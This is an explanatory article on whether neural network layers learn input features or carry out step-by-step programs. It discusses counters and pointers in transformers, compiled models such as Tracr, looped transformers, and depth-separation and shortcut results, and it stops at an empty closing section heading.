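# Whether deep networks learn iterative procedures rather than input features

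## What are the two accounts of what hidden layers do?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made by chaining together many simpler functions, called layers. The first layer takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Its output goes into the second layer, and so on, until the last layer gives an answer such as "dog". The layers between the input and the answer are called hidden layers. The training data contain photographs and correct answers but don't specify what the hidden layers should output, so training can produce any hidden-layer outputs that lead to correct answers.

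The more common account is that hidden layers learn to detect properties of the input, with simple properties in the early layers and abstract ones in the late layers. The less common account is that the layers are successive steps of a program, and that some of the numbers they pass along record the program's progress. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), a widely used textbook, gives both accounts within a few pages of its first chapter and treats them as two perspectives on one subject. They conflict only when someone makes a definite claim about a particular activation or series of layers.

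### Layers, activations and the residual stream

*Weights* are the numbers that training adjusts; afterwards they stay fixed, whatever the input. *Activations* are the numbers that a layer outputs for a given input, so they change with every photograph. In the plainest kind of layer,

$$h_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list of activations from the layer before, $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ hold the weights of layer $\ell$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function (a common choice replaces every negative number with zero). A single entry of $h_\ell$ is the activation of one *neuron*. Without the non-linear function there would be no point in stacking layers, because any number of them would do no more than one could.

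A layer of this kind replaces its input. Many deep networks since 2015 have used layers that add to it instead:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The path that carries $h_{\ell-1}$ forward unchanged is a *residual connection*, and image networks of this form are residual networks, or ResNets. Transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, have the same form. A transformer cuts text into short pieces, *tokens*, and carries a separate list of activations for each position in the text. Each layer then adds two things. Its *attention* heads move information between positions: a head computes a "query" at one position and a "key" at each position it can draw on, compares them, and brings in information mostly from the positions whose keys match best. After that a small network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the list at each position by itself. Barez,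 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a sum, which in shortened form is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\bigl(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\bigr),$$

where $h_0$ is the encoded input and every other term is what one component added. The running total at each position is the *residual stream*. Whatever layer 3 adds is still in the total when layer 30 runs, unless some layer in between has cancelled it. Whether layer 30 makes any use of it is another matter, and the formula leaves that open.

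### The feature account

In Goodfellow and colleagues' illustration, the first hidden layer finds edges by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels. The second layer can then find corners and extended contours, which are collections of edges. The third finds parts of objects, which are particular collections of corners and contours, and the output layer can use these parts to identify a car, a person or an animal. This arrangement is attractive because no single step is very hard. A wheel is a good sign of a car, but describing a wheel in terms of pixels is difficult because a shadow may fall across it or a fender may hide half of it.

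An *input feature* is a property of the input, such as an edge or a topic, that part of the activations represents. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) call the idea that layers learn such features the representation view, and think it probably goes back to the neurophysiologists Hubel and Wiesel in 1962. It gained direct support in 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, had learned. Barez and colleagues recount that the early layers detected edges and the deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns.

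Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, had a further reason to adopt this account. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, Olah argues that a network accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by going through them. A programmer who reverse-engineers an unfamiliar program has the same difficulty, and gets around it by reading the code, which is short compared with a list of everything the program might do. But a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, each weight sets how much one activation affects another, so nobody can interpret the weight before interpreting the activations. A list of thousands of activations is intelligible only if it can be divided into parts that one can understand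 separately, and features were meant to be those parts.

Single neurons were the obvious candidates, and some neurons fit. Olah mentions curve detectors and car detectors in the image network InceptionV1. Many other neurons respond strongly to several things that seem to have no connection, so researchers turned from neurons to *directions*. The activations of a layer are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a direction $\phi$ in that space is a fixed pattern across many neurons. The projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the pattern is present. In the strong version of the idea, the whole state of a layer is close to a weighted sum of such patterns,

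$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with one direction for each concept and a strength $\alpha_i$ that depends on the input $x$. The directions can outnumber the neurons if they are only nearly, and not exactly, at right angles to one another.

The weak version, that *some* concepts have their own direction, has good support. Simple linear readouts recover many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to the activations can shift a model's output in the expected way. The strong version has weaker support. Barez and colleagues cite a fair number of counterexamples and conclude that linear directions are a useful approximation in some settings. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued against the strong version. In a later review, its author wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title.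 He or she also argued that representations get their meaning from the functions they serve in the network, so research should start with function.

"Feature" can mean a property of the input that the network represents or a basic variable of the algorithm that the network runs. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* uses a toy case to show how much the two can differ. A network classifies each picture as containing a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Suppose it works out colour and shape separately at one layer and combines them at the next. The variables of its algorithm are then redness and cubeness. But someone could equally describe that layer with four features, one for each kind of object, or with one feature for every picture examined, and still account for the network's behaviour on those pictures. The essay's author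 knows of no features that can definitively be called variables of the algorithm except those in toy models that researchers trained on algorithmic tasks.

So the feature account here is a claim about *input* features. Olah prefers a broader definition, in which features are the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed. A stored step count could qualify as a feature under that definition.

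### The program account

The textbook's second description, which is brief, is that depth lets a network learn a program with several steps. In this view, each layer's activations are the state of the computer's memory after it has executed another set of instructions in parallel. The instructions run in parallel because all the neurons in a layer compute at once, but the next layer can't be computed until they finish. A deeper network can execute more instructions in sequence, which is useful because later instructions can refer back to the results of earlier ones.

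This much is compatible with the view that hidden layers learn input features. Olah draws the same parallel, with weights as the compiled program and activations as its memory, and uses it to argue for the search for features. But Goodfellow and colleagues add that some of what is in memory need not describe the input. It may be state information "analogous to a counter or pointer" in an ordinary program, which has "nothing to do with the content of the input specifically" and helps the model to organise its processing. A *counter* is a stored number that records how many items or steps a program has processed. A *pointer* is a stored value that gives the location of some information, as a page number in an index does, and using it to fetch that information is called *dereferencing*. In a network, both would be *bookkeeping values*, activations whose role is to steer the network's own processing.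 Goodfellow and colleagues are suggesting what activations could hold, and the textbook passage cites no experiment and names no trained network that contains such values.

A small task illustrates the difference between the two accounts. A ball sits under the left-hand cup of three. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, then the left and right cups, which moves the ball to the middle, to the right, and back to the left. A network receives the ball's starting position and all the swaps at once, as text, and has three hidden layers to work out where the ball ends up.

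| After layer | Input features, built up into larger ones | The memory of a program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ball starts left; swap one is left–middle; swap two is middle–right; swap three is left–right | Ball: middle. Swaps done: 1 |
| 2 | Ball starts left; swaps one and two together carry a ball from left to right; swap three is left–right | Ball: right. Swaps done: 2 |
| 3 | All the swaps together carry a ball from left to left, so the ball ends left | Ball: left. Swaps done: 3 |

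Both columns end with the answer. In the feature column, each layer describes a longer stretch of the input than the one before. In the program column, each layer overwrites the ball's position and updates a counter, which is 2 after the second layer regardless of which cups moved or where the ball began. The counter also serves as a pointer to the next swap in the list. The values in the program column are functions of the input too, as all activations are, so the difference between the columns has to show in how later layers use those values. A network could also fit neither column and simply memorise the answers, since three starting places and three possible swaps at each of three steps give only 81 versions of the task.

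A change to the task brings in dereferencing. A red ball starts under the left cup, a green one under the middle cup and a blue one under the right cup, and the question is which colour is on the left after the same three swaps. A program can work backwards through the swaps, storing only a place. The ball that ends on the left was on the right before the third swap, in the middle before the second, and on the left before the first, so the stored value goes from "right" to "middle" to "left". The program uses colour only at the last step, when it dereferences "left" by looking up what started there and gets "red".

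### Repetition, serial dependence and bookkeeping

The phrase "iterative procedure" combines three claims, and a network can satisfy any one of them without the others. The cup-and-ball program satisfies all three. The first is *repetition*, which means that several layers apply much the same operation to the same kind of representation, in this case a swap to a ball position. The second is *serial dependence*, which means that a later layer's computation needs a result from an earlier layer. For example, the third swap cannot move the ball until an earlier layer has computed where the second swap left it. The third is that some activations are *bookkeeping values*.

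The textbook's image classifier has serial dependence but no repetition. Its second layer needs the edges that the first layer found, but it performs a different operation on them and produces a different kind of output, contours. Both the feature account and the program account therefore predict serial dependence, so evidence that later layers need earlier ones favours neither. Real networks of the older kind behave as both accounts predict. Greff and colleagues report an experiment by Veit and others on VGG, a 15-layer network trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. Removing any one layer raised the error rate to around 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

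Layers can repeat an operation without depending on each other's results. In a hypothetical residual network, every layer could check a different patch of a photograph for signs of a dog and add a score to a running total. The operation is the same each time, but no layer depends on the total so far. In the formula above, $F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ would be the same if the layer computed it from $h_0$, so the layers could run in any order, or all at once. Actual ResNets are partly like this. Veit and others found that removing a single layer usually reduced accuracy only slightly, though the early layers and those that change the size of the representation mattered more. When they shuffled layers of matching size in a 110-layer ResNet, the error rose smoothly as they shuffled more, and many of the new orders did only slight harm. Greff and colleagues explain such results as "unrolled iterative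 estimation", in which a group of layers works on one set of features without replacing it.

A network could also have repetition and serial dependence without any bookkeeping, such as a counter or pointer. One method for finding the square root of 2 starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. Starting from 1, the guesses run 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142. Each step applies the same operation to the previous result, but the only number kept in memory is the current guess. A network that works this way performs *iterative refinement*, in which each layer improves an existing estimate. Tracking the ball under the cups is different, because its position after two swaps ("right") is not a rough version of the final answer ("left"). Evidence that a network's layers refine an estimate is therefore not evidence that they can track a ball through a series of swaps.

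Even for the cups, the program doesn't need a counter. If training has fitted the first layer's weights to the first swap on the list, the second layer's to the second and the third layer's to the third, each layer makes the right swap without any activation recording the step number. A counter becomes useful when every step uses the same weights, but even then the program could instead cross each swap off the list after making it.

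Bookkeeping values need neither repetition nor much depth. The original transformer adds a code for each token's position to the input before the first layer runs, and a single attention head can use those codes to fetch information from the token just before the current one. The codes carry no information about what the head will find there. Such values could be hard to notice for anyone who expects input features. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the possibility of "ID" vectors, labels that a network may use to link related pieces of information. An ID vector may encode information by reference instead of by value. It would then appear as a "feature" with no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs or outputs, so a search for directions with a recognisable meaning might miss it.

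## Can a stack of layers hold a counter or a pointer?

With the right weights, an ordinary transformer can store an address, look up the contents of that address, and count. Writing such weights by hand is enough to prove this, without any training. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard recipes. Looking up an address and counting take about one attention head each.

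### How one attention head dereferences a pointer

Besides queries and keys, an attention head computes a *value* at each position, which is what it brings back from there. All three are short lists of numbers, and the head gets each by multiplying the activations at a position by a weight matrix. For a head at position $i$,

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{\beta s_{im}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

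The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query matches the key at position $j$. The middle formula, *softmax*, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger $\beta$ gives more of the weight to the best match. The output $c_i$ is the weighted average of the values.

In the last step of the coloured-ball task, the program has worked backwards to "left" and must find which ball started there. Three positions can stand for the three cups, with arbitrary numbers for the colours (red is 2, green is 8 and blue is 5). Each position also carries a *one-hot* code for its own place, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The pointer "left" is a copy of the left cup's code, (1, 0, 0). The query matrix selects the pointer, the key matrix selects each position's own code, and the value matrix selects the colour.

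| Position | Key | Value | Score against (1, 0, 0) | Weight if β = 1 | Weight if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.9999 |
| Middle | (0, 1, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.00005 |
| Right | (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.00005 |

With $\beta = 1$ the head returns 3.9, a blend that matches no colour's number. With $\beta = 10$ it returns 2.0004, almost exactly the number for red. If the pointer changes to (0, 0, 1), the same weights return blue. If a different ball goes under the left cup, the original pointer returns the new ball's colour. A head that always attends to the previous token also returns whatever is stored there, but no pointer can redirect it, because its weights fix the address relative to its own position.

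One-hot codes are wasteful, since a text of 100,000 tokens would need codes with 100,000 entries. Yang and colleagues describe cheaper ones. In one recipe the query for place $p$ is $(p, 1)$ and the key at place $j$ is $(2j, -j^2)$, so the score is

$$2pj - j^2 = p^2 - (p-j)^2,$$

which is largest exactly when $j = p$. For $p = 3$, the scores at places 1 to 4 are 5, 8, 9 and 8.

The head may fetch a value that is itself a pointer. A later layer then has to follow it, because the second query does not exist until the first lookup is complete.

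### How attention counts

If the head's query and key matrices contain only zeros, every score is 0 and each of the $n$ positions gets the weight $1/n$. If the value is 1 wherever the letter x appears and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is the number of x's divided by $n$. For the letters x, a, c, x, the output is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

This is a proportion, so 1/2 could also mean ten x's among twenty letters. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) recovers the count itself using a special token at the start of the sequence. The head attends equally to the start token and the $w$ matching positions, and the value is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. The head therefore outputs $x = 1/(1+w)$, from which the MLP computes $w = 1/x - 1$. With two matches, $x$ is 1/3 and the MLP computes $3 - 1 = 2$.

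The head counts by taking in all the positions at once instead of adding one at a time. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) calls this the parallel method, as opposed to the iterative one. That work could map a single transformer layer onto the parallel method only after modifying the layer, so even a simple procedure may not fit a standard layer exactly.

It is also debatable whether the result is bookkeeping. "This text contains two x's" is a property of the input, so it is an input feature. But a later layer could use the count to determine which positions it attends to, and the same activation would then also control the network's processing.

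### Programs compiled into weights

A stack of layers can hold a counter or a pointer, as a sorting program written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) shows. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced this small programming language, designed so that every program in it corresponds to a transformer. A variable in RASP is a whole sequence, with one entry per position. Some operations change each entry separately, as an MLP does. Combining entries from different positions takes two operations, which together correspond to an attention head. "Select" compares all pairs of positions by some rule, such as "has the same letter", and marks the pairs that satisfy it. For each position, "aggregate" then averages the values at the positions paired with it. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a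 fixed number of layers.

Weiss and colleagues' compiler works out how many layers and heads are enough to run a program, but it doesn't produce the weights. Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, does. It represents the program as a graph of operations, turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head, and places it in a layer after everything it depends on. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. For example, a program that computes the fraction of letters so far that are x's becomes a transformer with 14 numbers in the stream at each position. Twelve of them hold the encoded input. An MLP uses the thirteenth to record whether the current letter is an x, and the attention head after it writes the fraction to the last.

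Suppose the sorting program receives 30, 10, 20. For each number, one head and one MLP count how many of the others are smaller, which gives 2, 0 and 1. If positions in the sorted list are numbered from zero, these counts are also the numbers' sorted positions. At each output position, a second head then copies the number whose count equals that position, so the output is 10, 20, 30. The second head therefore uses the activation that stores the count as an address. A researcher who looked only at what this activation correlates with would correctly call it an input feature, "the rank of this number", but would miss its use as an address.

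Tracr is useful for interpretability research because the right answer is known beforehand, so researchers can check whether a method finds it. Lindner and colleagues advise treating this test as a minimum requirement. Compiled models are simpler than trained ones, and a variable is unusually easy to spot when it shares its dimensions with no other variable.

### A transformer that runs any program

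A Tracr model has its program in the weights, so longer programs generally need more layers. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) put the program in the input instead. The same weights can execute any of the program's instructions. Each pass through the transformer executes one instruction, and the output becomes the input for the next pass. A network that applies the same block of layers, with the same weights, several times is a *looped network*.

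The input is a row of columns divided into three regions: the *scratchpad* is working space, the *memory* holds data, and the *commands* are the program's instructions. Each column carries its own number in binary, with −1 in place of 0. In a row of eight columns numbered from 0, for example, column 5 (binary 101) has the code (+1, −1, +1). The dot product of a three-digit code with itself is 3, and with any other such code it is at most 1, so an attention head can use a code to look up a column. A pointer is a copy of a column's code. One pointer in the scratchpad, the *program counter*, gives the column of the next instruction.

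The machine needs only one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). It subtracts the number in column a from the number in column b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to the instruction in column c, and otherwise it goes on to the next one. With unlimited memory, a computer that has only this instruction can run any program.

Say column 2 holds the number 3, column 3 holds the number 5, and the program counter points to column 5, which contains the instruction (2, 3, 7). One pass through the transformer does the following.

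1. **Fetch.** A head uses the program counter as its query and copies the instruction into the scratchpad, which now holds pointers to columns 2, 3 and 7.
2. **Read.** Two heads dereference the pointers to columns 2 and 3 at the same time and bring back 3 and 5.
3. **Subtract.** MLPs compute 5 − 3 = 2 in binary. They flip the bits of 3 and add 1, which gives −3, and then add 5.
4. **Write.** A head uses the pointer to column 3 again, this time to replace the 5 there with 2.
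5. **Branch.** An MLP sets a flag $f$ to 1 if the result is zero or less and to 0 otherwise. Here $f$ is 0, so the program counter moves on to column 6.

If column 6 contains the same instruction, the next pass computes 2 − 3 = −1, and the program counter jumps to column 7. The choice between moving on and jumping is a single formula,

$$p_{\text{new}} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_{\text{next}} - f\mathbf{1}) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_c - (1-f)\mathbf{1}) - \mathbf{1},$$

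where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, $p_{\text{next}}$ is the code of the next column and $p_c$ is the code of the jump target. When $f = 0$ the second term vanishes and the rest gives back $p_{\text{next}}$. When $f = 1$ the first term vanishes and the rest gives back $p_c$.

Some of the machinery only corrects attention's output. In the fetch step, the scratchpad column matches the program counter as well as column 5 does, because the scratchpad holds the program counter. The head therefore returns the average of the two columns' contents, and an MLP recovers the instruction by doubling the average and subtracting the scratchpad's previous contents. A final layer rounds every entry to the nearest permitted value, which removes the small errors left by softmax. To halt, the program ends with an instruction that subtracts 0 from −1 and jumps to itself.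 Further passes then change nothing, so the machine has reached a *fixed point*.

Each pass through the loop uses nine layers with two heads each. Giannou and colleagues also allow richer instructions. With 13 layers and a single head, their looped transformers can approximately invert a matrix or train a small neural network on examples in the input. The number of layers and heads does not depend on the length of the program. A program that runs for more steps needs more passes, and a longer input needs slightly longer position codes.

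### When does a network have to store the step number?

Most networks have no use for a program counter of this kind, because each layer can have weights fitted to its own step, as in the cup example. If $\theta$ stands for weights, the difference is between

$$h_\ell = F(h_{\ell-1};\, \theta_\ell) \quad \text{(ordinary)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_t = F(h_{t-1};\, \theta) \quad \text{(looped)}.$$

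Tracr models are ordinary networks, not looped ones. In a looped network, $F$ is the same on every pass, so identical states always lead to identical next states. This would be a problem for the single ball under the cups, which starts on the left and is back on the left after all three swaps. If the state contained only the list of swaps and the ball's position, it would be the same before the fourth pass as before the first, and the network would repeat the swaps forever. Something has to distinguish the finished state from the initial one. The network can store the step number, as Giannou and colleagues' machine in effect does with its program counter, or a designer can supply it from outside by adding a code for the current pass to the activations each time. The network can also cross each swap off the list, although the crossed-off list is itself a sort of bookkeeping. Some procedures,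 like the square-root method, need no step number because extra passes do no harm. Experiments on trained looped models test which of these a network learns when nobody chooses the weights by hand.

So the failure to find a step counter in an ordinary language model is little evidence against the program account, because a sensible program for such a network wouldn't have one. A pointer is different, because the place to look next often depends on the input, and fixed weights cannot contain an address that changes from one input to another. Nor can they contain a count that depends on the input, such as the number of brackets still open. In networks whose layers don't share weights, pointers and counts of this kind are therefore more promising to look for than step counters.

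### Networks with memory built in

Before transformers existed, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) connected a neural network to a separate memory, a table of numbers, and trained the network to use it. The network reads and writes the table through "heads", each of which spreads a set of weights over the rows, much as attention does over positions. A head can find a row by its content. It can also shift its previous weights by a row or so, which makes it a movable pointer.

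Graves and colleagues trained the system to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors. It could then copy much longer ones. On a sequence of 120 it made only a few mistakes, though one, a duplicated vector, pushed everything after it out of place. An LSTM, a recurrent network without a separate memory, got rapidly worse beyond length 20. The movements of the heads showed that the system had learned roughly the procedure a human programmer would write. It wrote each vector to a row and moved on one row, and at the end of the input it went back to the start and read the rows in the same order.

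Counting went less well. In a second task, the system had to repeat the copy a given number of times, up to ten in training, and then produce an end marker. When asked for more than ten repeats, it kept copying fairly accurately but lost count, producing the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues think this probably happened because the number of repeats was represented as a single quantity, which doesn't extend easily beyond the range seen in training.

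According to *Neural Random Access Machines*, the Neural Turing Machine's memory addressing does not fully support pointers, and many natural algorithms are cumbersome without them. The paper presents a model that can manipulate and dereference pointers, and reports that it could learn tasks that use them, "provided that they are not too difficult".

Training can find procedures that use pointers, at least when the architecture already includes the pointer operations. Graves and colleagues found that some kinds of generalisation required a built-in operation for shifting between memory rows. A plain transformer has no such operation, so its weights have to implement an equivalent.

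### From possible weights to trained weights

The existence of weights that run a program does not show that training finds them. Giannou and colleagues speculate that large language models might use similar subroutines, but add that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how real language models are trained. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes short RASP programs as "easy to represent" for a transformer, but such programs may not be easy to learn.

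Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the sizes those programs required, without using the programs in training. The best network for each task scored above 99.5%, except on one task, where it scored 96%. So the sizes were sufficient, but the networks' attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each letter occurs in a sequence with a start token.

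Networks trained to sort learned a different method from the hand-written program. Weiss and colleagues' program needs two layers, but networks with only one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, or 99.9% with twice as many heads. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the input. They seem to have counted how often each symbol occurs, which works because there are few possible symbols, and each position can then compute its own output from the counts. This method doesn't need the address that the second head follows in the compiled version. Gradient descent could produce attention patterns like the program's on sorting and two other tasks, with accuracy still above 99%, but only when Weiss and colleagues rewarded those patterns directly during training.

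Lindner and colleagues gave training much less freedom, but the resulting model still differed from the original. They froze the compiled sorting model's weights and trained only a projection that compressed its residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for departing from the original layer outputs. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the compiled model's, where 1 means the same direction. The difference came from the address, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot code and the compressed model apparently stores as a single number. Anyone looking for the one-hot code in the compressed model would have wrongly concluded that it had no pointer.

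## How much step-by-step computation does depth allow?

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a network can take in one forward pass. However, about a dozen layers are enough for some tasks that seem to need a thousand steps in a row, because another method needs far fewer.

### Two ways to measure depth

One of the two measures of depth that Goodfellow and colleagues describe is the length of the longest path through a flow chart of the computation. This length depends on what counts as a single step. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies an S-shaped function to the sum. It has three steps if multiplication, addition and the S-shaped function are the basic operations, or one step if logistic regression is itself a basic operation. Counting a network's layers measures depth in this way, with the layer as the basic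 operation.

The other measure is the depth of a graph that links each concept to the simpler concepts that define it. Goodfellow and colleagues use the example of a face with one eye in shadow. A system may at first detect only the other eye, then detect the face, from which it can infer that a second eye is probably there too. The graph of concepts has two layers, one for eyes and one for faces. But if the system refines its estimate of each concept $n$ times using the other, the computation has $2n$ layers. With ten rounds of refinement, a 20-layer network would contain only two levels of abstraction.

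### What ten repetitions can do

The function

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

needs only two neurons. Between 0 and 1 its graph is a tent, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, peaks at $x = 1/2$ and falls back to 0. Now apply $f$ to its own output. While $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $f(x)$ passes through every value from 0 to 1, so $f(f(x))$ rises and falls once. It does the same again while $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1. The graph now has two tents and four straight pieces, and each further application doubles both numbers. Ten applications give 1,024 pieces and take ten hidden layers of two neurons each, or 20 neurons in all.

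A network with one hidden layer can only add up the outputs of its neurons. Each ReLU neuron puts at most one bend in the graph, so $m$ neurons give at most $m + 1$ straight pieces. Producing the same graph, with its 1,024 pieces, therefore takes at least 1,023 neurons. For 20 applications, a network with one hidden layer needs more than a million neurons, while the deep network uses 40.

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) proves that a deep network can fit some data with far fewer neurons than a shallow one needs. If two functions have $a$ and $b$ straight pieces, their sum has at most $a + b$, but applying one to the other can give $ab$. A network with $l$ layers of $m$ ReLU neurons therefore has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces, a limit that grows exponentially with depth. Telgarsky considers $2^k$ evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1.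 For $k = 43$, a network with 86 layers of two neurons each can label every point correctly. Any network with two layers of up to 524,288 neurons each gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to approximation. For every $k$, there is a function that a network with about $2k^3$ layers and about $3k^3$ neurons can compute, but that every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ neurons approximates with an average error of at least 1/64. A version of this result in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) needs only about $k^2$ layers in the deep network.

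The tent network has repetition and serial dependence, since every layer does the same thing to the previous layer's output. Telgarsky's construction also works as a looped network, with three distinct neurons applied $k$ times. But the network doesn't refine an estimate, because each further application gives a different function with twice as many pieces. Its activations also don't contain a counter, since the depth is fixed in advance.

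However, few ordinary tasks require a function as steep as the one in this example. After ten applications the slope is 1,024, so moving $x$ by a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) avoids such steep functions and still proves an exponential gap, though only between two layers and three. The gap in the example also depends on what a single neuron can compute. Ten applications of $f$ produce a regular wave of 512 triangles, and a neuron that computed a triangle wave could produce it in one step.

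### Eight hops in three steps

Shallow ReLU networks have no efficient way to skip the intermediate applications of $f$, but steps can be skipped efficiently when following pointers. Suppose each of eight cells stores the number of another cell, and we want to find the cell eight hops from cell 1. The row "1 hop" below shows the stored pointers. A program that follows them one at a time goes from cell 1 to 4, 7, 2, 6, 1, 4, 7 and finally 2, which takes eight steps, each depending on the one before.

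*Pointer doubling* needs three. In each step, every cell looks at the cell it points to and copies the pointer it finds there.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop (given) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 hops (first doubling) | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 hops (second doubling) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 hops (third doubling) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

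Cell 1 starts with a pointer to cell 4. Cell 4 points to 7, so the first doubling changes cell 1's pointer to 7. By then cell 7 points to 6, so the second doubling changes cell 1's pointer to 6. Cell 6 now points to 2, so the third doubling gives 2, which is the answer. The method makes 24 lookups instead of eight, but the eight lookups in each doubling don't depend on one another. A transformer can do all eight in one attention layer because every position sends its own query. Ten doublings are enough for 1,024 hops.

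Doubling still follows pointers, and it repeats a step that depends on the previous result. But it computes only the cells two, four and eight hops away, skipping those in between. Someone who expected the network to follow pointers one at a time might look in the activations for the result of the fifth hop, fail to find it, and wrongly conclude that the network follows no pointers.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, trained transformers on a task of this kind, called *k-hop*. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops lead to c. Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers with one attention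 head each are enough for $k$ hops. If a widely used conjecture about parallel computers is true, the depth of a reasonably small transformer has to grow at about this rate.

The trained models had two to six layers and received sequences of 100 letters, with $k$ from 0 to 16. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five layers for up to 8, and six layers for up to 16, as the formula predicts. A six-layer model making one hop per layer could make only six hops, so these models must have used a shortcut. Their attention patterns also closely matched intermediate results in the hand-built construction.

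Recurrent networks, which read the sequence one letter at a time, can't do this. Sanford and colleagues proved that they need at least $k$ layers unless their width grows with the length of the text.

### Shortcuts that replace a step-by-step program

The same trick works for the balls and cups. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied *finite automata*, machines that have a fixed number of states and change state with each input symbol. For the cups, the state is the arrangement of the balls and each symbol is a swap. A recurrent network can simulate any such machine by taking one step per symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input length.

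A shortcut always exists, because the network can combine later swaps without first computing where the balls are. One layer can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, halving the list of rearrangements. Repeating this reduces 100 swaps to a single rearrangement in seven rounds. In the earlier cup example, the input-feature column described a longer stretch of the swaps at each layer, and this shortcut does the same, but faster. So a network whose activations describe larger and larger parts of the input may also be running an efficient program, in which case both accounts would be right.

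Some automata need even less depth. For a light switch that each symbol either flips or leaves alone, one attention head and the MLP after it can count the flips and determine whether the number is odd. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is enough, whatever the length of the input, for every automaton that is "solvable", a term from algebra meaning roughly that it can be built from simple memory units and counters that wrap around like a clock. The automaton for cups with differently coloured balls is solvable with three or four cups but not with five.

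To test whether training finds shortcuts, Liu, Ash and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including those for rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, and the more complex automata needed more layers. They looked at some attention patterns but do not claim that the networks had learned the constructions in their proofs.

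The learned shortcuts broke easily. In training for the light-switch task, half of the symbols were flips. Accuracy fell when the test sequences had a different proportion of flips, and it fell sharply when they were longer than those in training. An LSTM, which is recurrent, made no mistakes in either case. The transformer probably counts the flips and has learned which counts are odd only for counts that occurred in training. A step-by-step program avoids this problem because it stores only whether the light is on. In this task, a counter in the activations would therefore be evidence against a step-by-step program.

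We therefore can't infer the number of program steps from the number of layers. Six layers can compute the result of 16 hops, while Giannou and colleagues' machine uses nine layers for a single instruction, and some layers may contribute nothing to the answer. Even when a language model tracks a changing state correctly, only experiments on its layers can show which method it uses and how much of its depth that method takes up.

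### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

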